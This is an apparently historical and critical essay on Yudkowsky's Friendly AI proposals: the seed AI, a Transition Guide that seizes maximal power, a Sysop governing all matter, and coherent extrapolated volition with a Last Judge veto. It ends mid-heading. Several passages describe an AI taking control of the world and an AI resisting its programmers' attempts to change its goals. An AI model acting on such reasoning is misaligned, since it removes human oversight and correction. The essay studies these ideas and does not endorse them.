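# Friendly AI as a Route to Utopia

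## What was Friendly AI, and what would giving up AI have meant?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving artificial intelligence whose goals stay benevolent towards humans as its power grows. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, developed the idea in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had helped found, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most people who know the idea today see it as a safety proposal, a way to keep a very capable machine from destroying its makers. Yudkowsky and his colleagues intended it as one, but they also expected such a machine to bring about a far better world, which they wrote about at length between 2001 and 2009.

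For someone with this second expectation, giving up AI would mean losing their expected way to end disease and poverty. They therefore have a motive to keep pursuing AI that someone who sees only danger in it lacks. How far that motive explains the early opposition to stopping AI depends partly on whether Yudkowsky's hope for AI came before his fear of it.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because a superintelligence must also excel at science, engineering, persuasion and planning. Yudkowsky hoped to create one from a "seed AI", which he described in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) as a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes the program a somewhat better designer, so the next one improves it further,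 and the cycle repeats until the program passes the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good had described much the same process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

In these writings, the Singularity is the change in the world that begins when minds smarter than humans exist. Other authors use the word more loosely, for accelerating technology. When Yudkowsky made the Singularity a goal in the 2000 plan, he also required that at least one such mind have enough power to "prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future".

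Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Yudkowsky's essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* presents it as ordinary humanism with an exception removed. If life is good and sickness is bad, he sees no reason why that should reverse at some age. Anyone who agrees will count a death from old age as a loss that better technology might have prevented, and will tend to see delay as harmful.

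The capital letter in "Friendly" marks a technical term. Yudkowsky's institute described it as "goal architectures for benevolence" in an announcement of about April 2001, which the nanotechnology organisation Foresight Institute carried as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The term concerns what a system aims at, and how its designers build those aims so that they survive when the system rewrites itself. A courteous machine whose goals drifted as it grew more powerful would not be Friendly.

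### Avoiding a catastrophe and reaching a better world

Two aims appear in the early writings, often in the same paragraph. One is preventive, to build AI that does not cause a catastrophe, and the other is positive, to build AI to reach a much better world than the present one.

A machine could achieve the preventive aim without advancing the positive one. A superintelligence that only looked for attempts to build dangerous AI and harmlessly disabled them would prevent an AI catastrophe, but people would still catch malaria, grow old and work at jobs they dislike.

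Not building AI would also avoid an AI catastrophe, and with less effort. So the danger from AI is not by itself a reason to build AI, unless somebody else is going to build it anyway. The reason must otherwise be the positive aim, or another danger against which AI would be the best defence. By 2000 Yudkowsky held both reasons, so it is hard to tell from that year's writings alone which one motivated him. His account of the preceding years helps to separate them.

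### Hope before fear

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traced his optimism to a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*. Pournelle was replying to writers who predicted in the 1960s and 1970s that famine and resource exhaustion were near. Yudkowsky came away seeing history as a conflict between scientists and engineers on one side and the sort of people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines on the other. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking easy applause or covertly trying to bring in regulation.

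Yudkowsky still thought in 2008 that some evidence supported the suspicion. He cited an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration's long approval process for new medicines prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs out, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. One reader objected in a comment that the estimate omits the quack remedies that sellers never try to bring to market because they know they would fail. The objection to the figures is fair, but the example matters here because it shows that Yudkowsky had learned to look for the unseen deaths that caution causes.

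Yudkowsky began to fear molecular nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, when he was about eighteen. This was the hypothetical engineering of machines atom by atom, some of which might copy themselves. In an argument over whether it would be easy to defend against such machines, other enthusiasts spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that offence had beaten defence since 1945. While winning the argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at risk.

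That discovery gave him a different reason to do what he had already planned. As he tells it in *Raised in Technophilia*, he decided to run "full steam ahead on AI" to have it before nanotechnology.

The plan Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, before he changed his mind, closely fits his later account of his own folly, so he does not seem to have exaggerated it much. He wanted a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. These dates were not forecasts but his guess at the deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He treated creating an AI as winning and outracing nanotechnology as the way to avoid losing. He said he assumed readers already knew why a Singularity was desirable. He defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, "thus permanently preventing the Singularity". Wars that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure", since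 most supporters would want to share the Singularity with as many people as possible. This description of failure suggests how central the Singularity had become to his thinking.

Yudkowsky expected political opposition and urged supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, but he was willing to consider moving the Friendly AI project to Australia or even China if milder laws became too inconvenient.

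According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, the institution that the plan called for, on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and the institute stated its purpose on its tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It soon dropped much of the original strategy and planned to have a private team write the seed AI, instead of the open-source industry that Yudkowsky had imagined. It kept the same goal, and in the 2001 announcement it described its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass humans.

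The word "Friendly" was part of the institute's purpose from early on, but it did not slow anyone down. Yudkowsky (2008) explained why in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Even after he had accepted that somebody would have to design the AI's benevolence, he did not feel that the design could fail. He thought humanity might perish before the Singularity, but that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". This rested on a belief that a superintelligence would necessarily follow human morality, which would make building one quickly close to a safety measure. Timelines Wiki says he gave up that belief between 2000 and 2003.

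He dates the loss of this belief to late 2002, though the summary that introduces this series of posts on the website LessWrong puts the final step in 2003. He worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had never had code ready to run, but he refused to take comfort from that because he had fully intended to write it. He had also argued carefully for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, and he now saw that good arguments would not have saved him. The only rule that could have was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

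Yudkowsky stopped preparing to write code and set out to learn what he did not know, but he still wanted the Singularity. A commenter under the post quotes a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations working on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone willing to provide at least $100 million a year. He added that his institute worked on AI because nobody was giving the matter enough attention to fund such research, and computers kept getting faster.

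Another reader, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the new rule risky. He argued that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that insisted on doing the safety work first would probably not be the first to finish. A third commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both remarks hold up, and they do not really conflict, since Legg was addressing what one careful project can achieve while others carry on, and the reply was about what that project should do with its own machine.

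### What Bill Joy wanted to give up

In the spring of 2000, while Yudkowsky was still planning to move quickly, Bill Joy proposed restraint. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and was far better known than Yudkowsky. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in the April issue of *Wired*, and Markoff (2000) reported on it that March. Joy worried about three fields he called genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He included advanced AI in robotics and warned that superintelligent machines could compete with humans for resources.

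The three technologies shared the danger of self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus, a nanomachine or a robot able to build robots could make more of itself, so the harm could grow far beyond the original act. Joy added that these technologies would need no large factories or rare materials, only knowledge and a fast computer, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he listed further differences from nuclear weapons: progress was faster, companies were driving it for profit whereas governments had controlled the bomb, and nobody could recall a deadly organism after its release.

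Bill Joy also did not expect better defences to be enough. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told the magazine editor Walker that a full defence against engineered disease would be like a perfect immune system, able to handle unknown threats as well as known ones, and he called that impossible.

His remedy was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent he cited the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons. Scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify compliance. He was less specific about how relinquishment would work. He told Salon that people's actions, the information itself or the tools would have to be restricted, and he floated the idea of secret patents before admitting that they might make matters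 worse. He could imagine managing, with difficulty, companies that held such powers in their laboratories, but he could not accept everyone holding them.

In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, from an October 1999 talk that he later expanded into the essay, Joy spoke of curing many diseases, ending poverty and making goods far cheaper. He and Yudkowsky both expected enormous benefits from technology and feared self-replicating machines. Joy thought it worth giving up some of the benefits for safety, while Yudkowsky looked to AI for both, and his institute would later reject relinquishment.

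The most common objection to giving up AI was that nobody could carry it out. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, wrote in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that Joy was relying on the whole species to agree, and that six billion people would not. Joy partly conceded the point when he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these developments in the commercial world.

### Relinquishment and a halt

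To relinquish a technology is to decide never to develop it. A halt can be lifted later, for instance when researchers have solved a safety problem or governments have agreed on inspections. When an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft after a crash, it expects the aircraft to fly again. Renouncing germ warfare, however, is relinquishment. Joy's precedent was of this permanent kind, and his definition includes no condition under which the forbidden research would resume.

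For anyone who holds the positive aim, relinquishing AI would be a much greater loss than halting it, because relinquishment gives up whatever good only AI could bring, while a halt postpones it. The delay may still do harm, since people die in the meantime and a temporary stop can become permanent. But a person can support a halt without giving up hope for that good, and may even support it for the sake of that hope.

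Yudkowsky's 2002 decision took the form of a halt, since it included a condition for continuing, but it covered only his own work. He described it as a correction to his plans and did not ask any government to stop other projects, even those he thought would end in disaster. Joy had shifted his emphasis by December 2003, when he told *Wired* that "these technologies won't stop themselves". According to the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*, he now wanted to give "the good guys a head start", which is closer to Yudkowsky's race of 2000 than to a halt or relinquishment.

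## What future did the first Friendly AI paper promise?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a technical paper nearly as long as a book, is mostly about how to build a goal system that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky's fullest early description of the world he hoped AI would bring is in an interlude of about seven pages called "Of Transition Guides and Sysops".

One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" matters because he assumed that an AI should mostly defer to what each person wants. Death might then be wrong only because people do not want to die, and probably nobody should stop a person who chooses it. He called this volition-based Friendliness. On its negative side, the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try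 to do something about them where it finds them. On its positive side, it should try to fulfil people's requests. Even the negative side goes well beyond avoiding an AI catastrophe, because an AI that tried to do something about involuntary death would have to work on ageing.

### The Transition Guide

Yudkowsky expected a single seed AI to pass the human level very quickly, and to be safe he planned for this to take only weeks or even hours. If its makers succeeded, it would become a Transition Guide, a Friendly AI able to influence the world in ways that no group of humans could. It would safely develop nanotechnology and whatever technologies came after it, and guide humanity through the Singularity.

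He used protein folding as an example of how thought could turn into physical power. An AI that understood how proteins fold could design some that work as machine parts, order the DNA for them from one commercial laboratory and have another make the proteins. It would then have nanotechnology in about the time the two laboratories took to fill the orders. AI programs have since become good at predicting protein structures, but no such nanotechnology has followed, so the step seems harder than he supposed. His case did not depend entirely on nanotechnology, since he thought a mind above the human level would be enormously powerful even without special machinery.

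A Transition Guide would first have to decide how much power to take. It could seize as much as possible, help in modest ways or do nothing, and in choosing it would decide "how much of the future should be decided". Yudkowsky thought it should race to superintelligence and gain as much material power as it could. People rightly fear concentrated power, he argued, because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, but a designed mind need not have that tendency. He also distinguished physical power from social power, since a being might be able to do anything to anyone without ever giving an order.

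He made this verdict depend entirely on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to examine the claim and decline the power if it was false. But an AI with no lust for power could still do terrible things with it. Elsewhere in the paper he discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. That machine does harm because it has the wrong goal, not because it is corrupt, so the case for giving an AI great power depends on getting its goals right as well as on leaving out human vices.

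### Endless growth for everyone

Yudkowsky described the life he hoped for before he described any means of keeping the peace. If individual wills were respected and a superintelligence supplied the technology, he expected "apotheosis", which usually means being made a god. He explained it as "the best of all possible worlds consonant with the laws of physics" and with individual rights. He wanted "endless growth for every human being and the new beings we create", in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. People would live forever and become everything they had dreamed of being, or perhaps pursue some greater quest that nobody can yet conceive. He did not think freedom from pain and stress would be enough, and he dismissed endless physical pleasure as sterile.

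He offered this as a "sample" of a better future and argued for it only briefly. He wrote that no fundamental barrier had kept humanity from moving from hunting and gathering to the Internet, although people had protested against almost every step and predicted terrible consequences. He concluded that nothing prevents the present world from changing. This history is a fair reason to expect large changes, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will be good or that growth can continue for ever.

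Yudkowsky disagreed with people who hold that pain is necessary for growth. He accepted that some kinds of human maturity require very unpleasant events, but he regarded this as a flaw in how human minds are built, which people could leave behind. He did not want his own opinion to settle the matter, so the Transition Guide would need enough philosophy to work out whether he, his opponents, or everyone was badly wrong. It might also find that the answer did not matter, because each person could decide for themselves.

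### One operating system for the Solar System

Immortal people would still need protection from one another. Yudkowsky discussed this problem using *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan. Most of its characters are uploads, minds that run on computers instead of brains. They live in "polises", machines perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of inhabitants or more. Yudkowsky recommended the book for its imagery, but complained that Egan never explained why being free, immortal and rich had alone made everybody peaceful.

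He then imagined building such a world from the present one, with each new seed AI founding a polis under its own definition of Friendliness. Sooner or later, he thought, one of these AIs would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone not already protected by a superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each AI independently had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, a hundred of them would include at least one about 63% of the time.

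Better shields would protect the polises from attack, but Yudkowsky thought they would create an even worse moral problem. Behind a perfect shield, the rulers of a polis could create and torture countless trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could stop them. He did not claim to know whether attack or defence would prevail once technology reached its limits.

His answer to both dangers was the Sysop, named after the person who runs a computer system. It would be a superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later in all of human space. Just as an ordinary operating system prevents one program from overwriting another's memory, the Sysop would make it impossible to kill, harm or alter people without their explicit permission. It would otherwise leave them free to do what they liked. In the paper's glossary he called it a "living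 peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would block aggressors before they could attack, and step in when anyone tried to create a victim inside a polis.

The Sysop would reduce the number of chances for disaster to one, which is a great improvement if the Sysop turns out to be good. If it turns out to be bad, nobody else would be left to resist it. Yudkowsky accepted this when he told designers to assume that they had to "get it right the first time", without making any error they could not recover from.

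He also sketched how the Sysop would arrive:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with tiny machines.
4. It offers every living person the choice of uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or staying on "Old Earth", perhaps only for a while to think it over.

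The fraction reflects a world population of about six billion at the time. If the Sun is included, each share of the Solar System would have somewhat more mass than Vesta, one of the largest asteroids. The offer would not depend on wealth, which Yudkowsky meant as a reply to people who feared that the Singularity would benefit only the rich.

Equal shares would not stay equal if uploads could copy themselves. A person who made a million copies and divided their share among them would leave each copy very little. If the Sysop kept redividing the Solar System to make shares equal again, people who made no copies would become poor as well. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the Solar System once and recording who owned what after that. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to give it a minimum amount of computing power, possibly enough for it to think at full speed and form new memories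 until the end of the universe. He offered this mainly to show that the problem had a solution.

He borrowed the word "pedestrians" for people who preferred to remain human with twentieth-century technology. He wrote that they have rights even though they are slow, and that you cannot just run them over. Since the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, he thought it fair to leave it to them if at least that fraction of humanity stayed behind. But the Sysop would remain there too, unobtrusively he hoped, to prevent anyone from building a torture polis or even building, on a home computer, an AI that could suffer. Each person could therefore choose how to live, but only under the Sysop.

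Consent also raises difficulties that Yudkowsky did not resolve. He quoted a passage from Egan's *Diaspora* in which a citizen who goes mad may spend thousands of years in pain, with a mind too damaged to authorise help. Egan presents this risk as inseparable from autonomy. Yudkowsky inserted questions into the passage, asking how the society defined consent and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. Advance permission would rescue people who had foreseen the danger, but for anyone who had not, the Sysop would still have to choose between relieving their suffering and respecting their lack of consent. Yudkowsky classed such cases as the "fine detail" of Friendliness.

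### Objections to a single all-powerful system

Yudkowsky listed four objections:

- Any being that holds so much power alone is bound to be untrustworthy.
- Relying on one system puts all of humanity's eggs in one basket.
- Imposing a single basic moral rule on everyone is wrong, even if the rule is this very objection.
- The frustration of people who hate Sysops might outweigh the frustration of people trapped in torture polises.

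He replied that all four are factual statements, and that if they were true, a Friendly AI would recognise this and bring about many independent civilisations instead.

This answer works reasonably well for the objection about eggs and baskets, which concerns the likely results of an arrangement. It works less well for the objection to imposing a moral rule, which looks like a moral judgement that evidence about consequences may never settle. It also relies on the AI to judge whether it should have power, which will not reassure people who distrust a single powerful entity.

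Yudkowsky also replied to those who think a community is more trustworthy than an individual. He argued that people need others to correct them because they are biased and good at rationalising their mistakes. An AI without those habits would not need colleagues to correct it, and he did not expect to do with two AIs what he could not do with one. This is persuasive for two copies of the same program, which would share any flaw. But two teams working separately might make different mistakes, and Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain.

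Yudkowsky replied to people who simply dislike interference that the Sysop could be invisible. A man could do as he pleased with the matter he owned and notice nothing unless he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, when he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He thought it unfair to call this "a God to rule over us all", unless the fact that people now age and die also counts as a malevolent god. But people fear rulers in large part because rulers have intentions, which ageing does not.

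In December 2001, a contributor to SL4, an internet mailing list about the far future, questioned the whole picture in a reply headed *Re: Sysop yet again*. The contributor argued that the Sysop's supposed concerns rest on present-day values and on the assumptions that people will remain separate individuals, will deal with the physical world much as they do now, and will value the removal of risk above what they must give up for it. If people can keep backups of themselves, the destruction of one body may not matter much. This weakens the case for guarding against some kinds of death, but a backup would not help a mind imprisoned in a torture polis.

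### A messenger with no fixed destination

Yudkowsky called the Sysop a side issue and did not propose to program it into an AI. He thought a Sysop was a likely consequence of altruism, given what he believed about the dangers of hostile AIs and sealed polises. If someone showed that neither danger was real, or that a Sysop would not help, he would lose his reason for expecting one. He doubted that the future would consist of separate polises running on top of the Sysop, because that did not seem strange enough to be real. He also allowed that all these speculations might be as wrong as the best guesses of a million years ago.

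An AI meant to correct its makers' picture of the future must be willing to have its own goals corrected. Suppose an AI is certain that it has the right three goals, and its programmers want to remove one. A future in which they succeed would satisfy only two of the three goals it has now, so it has a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as guesses about something it did not fully know. It could then take the programmers' correction as evidence, but could also find that they were mistaken. He thought a fuller version of this design could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called that conclusion "very tentative".

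At the end of the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the aim was to create "a messenger to send on ahead to find humanity's destiny" rather than a predictable tool. This makes the 2001 promise less definite than the details about asteroids' worth of property suggest. He promised an AI that would look for the best future at least as well and as altruistically as a human could, and apotheosis was his guess at what it would find. In 2004 he described the search differently, as coherent extrapolated volition.

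### Protection and improvement

The Sysop's ban on harm and its continued presence on Old Earth serve the preventive aim. Someone who wanted to go on living exactly as in 2001 would have as much reason to fear an aggressor AI as someone who longed for apotheosis. Uploading, the shares of the Solar System and endless growth serve the positive aim. A Sysop could withhold all of them and still stop both the aggressor and the torturers.

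The torture polis is harder to classify. Stopping it is clearly protection, but torture on that scale is possible only when a small machine can hold trillions of minds, and the same technology would make the pleasant polises possible. So part of the Sysop's work would be guarding against dangers that come with the better world.

The benefits might make a catastrophe less likely. Yudkowsky required that any individual's potential gain or loss from remaining uncertainties about Friendliness be tiny compared with what everyone would gain. If people believed this, they would have less reason to fight over who built the AI. He also wrote in the policy chapter that trustworthy AIs would calm the world considerably even without a Sysop.

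## How would coherent extrapolated volition work, and was it a plan for utopia?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a procedure an AI would use to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the first thing a Friendly AI should do and as his new account of how the AI should search for a good future.

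Yudkowsky divided the making of a Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a system's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and finding a way to specify any goal at all without wiping out humanity. CEV deals only with the second, which he ranked midway in difficulty. He thought the third was the hardest, because an AI trained to make humans smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared the paper to explaining why you want to fly to London, which is much easier than explaining a Boeing 747.

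### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky used the word, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

A friend who knows Fred's volition still has to choose how to act on it. The friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes in front of him, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time. These options differ in how much they leave Fred to decide, and that difference matters far more when an AI acts on behalf of everyone.

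The boxes are an easy case because Fred lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of artificial intelligence, and asked what he would want a Friendly AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Depending on how his life went, he might write quite different programs, and the present Fred might not recognise these future versions of himself. But some of his present wishes already apply, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

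Three provisional measures describe how far a prediction of this kind has moved from the actual person, and how reliable it is:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with nothing to show today which way it will go.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he did not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

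A volition can be distant without being spread out. For example, an AI might be nearly certain that a much wiser Fred would value something the present Fred cannot understand at all.

Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another and too ready to interfere for somebody else's good. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. He thought a genie that explained to Fred why his wish would kill him, then granted it because Fred insisted, would be hardly better than a murderer. This exception is reasonable only if the AI predicts people much better than they predict each other and has no tendency to meddle.

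### From one person to humanity

The definition extends the idea from Fred to everyone in eight clauses. Four of them describe improved versions of the people whose wishes the AI would predict. "Knew more" covers the example of the boxes. "Thought faster" also includes thinking better. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

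The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" accounts for desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore exclude the killing from Fred's medium-distance volition. He used "human" to describe what people are and "humane" to describe what they, being human, wish they were.

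"Had grown up farther together" means the AI should predict how people would influence one another as they matured. Someone who made every decision alone "in a padded cell" might become a very different person.

The other four clauses cover how the AI should use the predictions. Where they diverge because humanity still has important decisions to make, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Where people's wishes support one another, it may act on them. It should count only the desires that people would want it to count. It may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

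The AI would not need to forecast anyone's life perfectly, because it would be predicting a population. Yudkowsky imagined it becoming 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of a fully extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition, which might be enough to act on. A harder problem is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. Forbidding such models would make the predictions less accurate and might bias them, perhaps especially about which simulations are conscious. Yudkowsky had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

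### Why "no" needs less agreement than "yes"

Yudkowsky defined coherence in CEV as strong agreement between many volitions that are clear and predictable, with no strong disagreement against them. Unlike a majority vote, CEV considers how strongly felt and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

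He gave no formula, but a simple weighting shows how this could happen. If each member of the 60% counts for one unit and each member of the 10% for seven, the minority wins by 70 to 60 in every hundred people. The result depends entirely on the weights, and he did not explain how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, a problem economists have argued over for generations.

He also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If there are a thousand possible futures, requiring one rules out the other 999, so a mistaken requirement usually does much more harm than a mistaken ban on a single future. A ban on most of the futures would be nearly as drastic as requiring one, so it would need correspondingly more agreement than a narrow ban.

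Yudkowsky used cheesecake as an example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The further ahead the AI looks, the less it should trust those future selves' instructions to do something, but it should discount their warnings of regret less.

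If the predictions were too chaotic, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. The attempt would then fail visibly and without harm.

### A first step and a place to live

CEV was meant as an initial dynamic, a procedure that an AI runs first to work out what humanity wants and that may then replace itself. In effect, the AI would use CEV to determine what code humanity would like it to run. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, a different kind of superintelligence, or no AI at all.

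Yudkowsky also thought that CEV would make a "Nice Place To Live" if people kept it running. This lasting world would have a few background rules that worked like laws of nature, and it would not arrange the details of anybody's life. People could learn all the rules in a reasonable time and predict what would happen under them. He pointed out that the present world also has background rules, one of which is that everyone ages, weakens and dies. He called that rule the opposite of what he would prefer.

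Yudkowsky kept his ideas for a pleasant world out of the initial dynamic for several reasons. Including them would make the dynamic harder to build, and they were guesses that might be wrong. They matter only if humanity wants to live under CEV, and a decent initial dynamic should be able to discover them for itself. Some would be hard to remove once programmers had put them in. He also thought they were "too much fun to speculate about".

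He admitted that he had confused the two purposes in the essay and noticed the mistake two days later. He left the original passages in and added a correction that affects the rules about agreement. If every change needed broad agreement, humanity might never get far from the programmers' first attempt, since even abolishing the need for compromise would require a compromise. So he reclassified those rules as features of a Nice Place to Live, which the initial dynamic might or might not include. A strong enough result should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

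This correction makes the cheesecake example less reassuring, because the bias towards caution might not apply when the AI makes its most important choice, which is what should replace CEV. He warned that he was still working on these issues and might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

### The hopes and the victory party

Yudkowsky listed the hope of a much better world among his motives for designing CEV, but he left humanity to choose what that world would be, so CEV was not a plan for any particular utopia. He wanted to protect the six billion people then alive and a future of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" with stars and galaxies for cities. He gave the present generation a special place because the values of all later generations would grow from theirs.

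He wanted more than human survival. He referred to *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress without regard for their liberty. Those robots would achieve the preventive aim, but he wrote that in such a world "the future of humankind is lost".

He also hoped for moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and later generations may be as appalled by something we accept now as we are by slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI that enforced the morality of 2004 would preserve that morality's mistakes, so he wanted CEV to look far enough ahead to find them early. He complained that other people proposed giving an AI "Four Great Moral Principles" with no way to abandon them if they were wrong.

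Even so, he expected CEV to start with something more modest than the apotheosis he had imagined in 2001. He guessed that humanity would want it to give "emergency first aid" and then leave people to do their own work and decide their own future. If people did live under CEV, he thought, it should be for long enough to give them "a breathing space to grow up". As their decisions came closer to their volitions, ordinary voting could take over. He advised humanity to take it slowly after the Singularity. This doesn't rule out apotheosis, but people would come to it later and by their own choice.

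One reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that rescue by an AI would be an alien gift to a humanity that had failed to solve its own problems, and asked why people should not improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and donors were human and intended the rescue, so on an abstract level he would call it humanity solving its own problems. This addresses who deserves the credit, but Atkins was also asking whether people would learn to look after themselves. Yudkowsky relied on the breathing space to answer that.

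He also warned repeatedly against dwelling on these hopes. Arguing about what a Friendly AI should want, he wrote, was like planning the "Victory Party After The Revolution" before humanity had any prospect of putting up a fight. If nobody solved the technical problem, the designers' good intentions would not affect the outcome. He thought the choice of goal mattered, since most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc, but that people spent too much time on it because it was the easiest part to argue about.

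On the SL4 mailing list, he announced a fee for arguing about what CEV would decide or what world it would create. People had to have donated this much to the Singularity Institute:

| Donation | Permission to argue |
|---|---|
| $10 | 48 hours |
| $50 | One month |
| $200 | One year |
| $1,000 | Until the Singularity |

Yudkowsky charged a fee for speculating about the good future, and past donations counted toward it. Technical discussion and pointing out problems were free, though he promised to bill anyone who tried to pass off speculation as a problem. The fee seems to have been partly a joke and partly fundraising, but he seems to have sincerely feared that picturing the good future would absorb the people whose help he needed to reach it. He probably charged for the subject because his readers found it so attractive.

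### The Last Judge and the off switch

CEV might work exactly as its programmers designed it and still harm people. They could guard against this by checking the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the AI, but Yudkowsky thought that even a good future would contain something shocking. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to the people of 1800. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. Letting people veto the predicted future might therefore block moral progress, but without a veto there would be no safeguard against a disaster.

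He suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and approve or reject it. He had not decided whether this was necessary, and thought the theory of Friendly AI would eventually determine how to check the system.

The judge could veto the outcome but not ask for changes. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Someone who could adjust the outcome would in effect rule the world, which is far more power than a veto gives. But a judge who kept refusing until a pleasing future appeared would also be steering. Yudkowsky therefore suggested allowing about three attempts, which gives the programmers roughly 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, which would give them four bits.

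Until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, he wrote, they could always say no, "and humanity will be no worse off than before". This assurance does not cover anything after release, when the programmers would have no special role and no off switch. It also compares humanity only with its position before the project, which he considered desperate. He wrote that the Earth was due to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces at some unknown date, as cheaper computing made it easier for careless people to build an AI. If the first attempts at CEV failed, he thought it might be better to carry on, despite complaints of gerrymandering, than to "give up and let humanity perish".

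### What if people would never agree?

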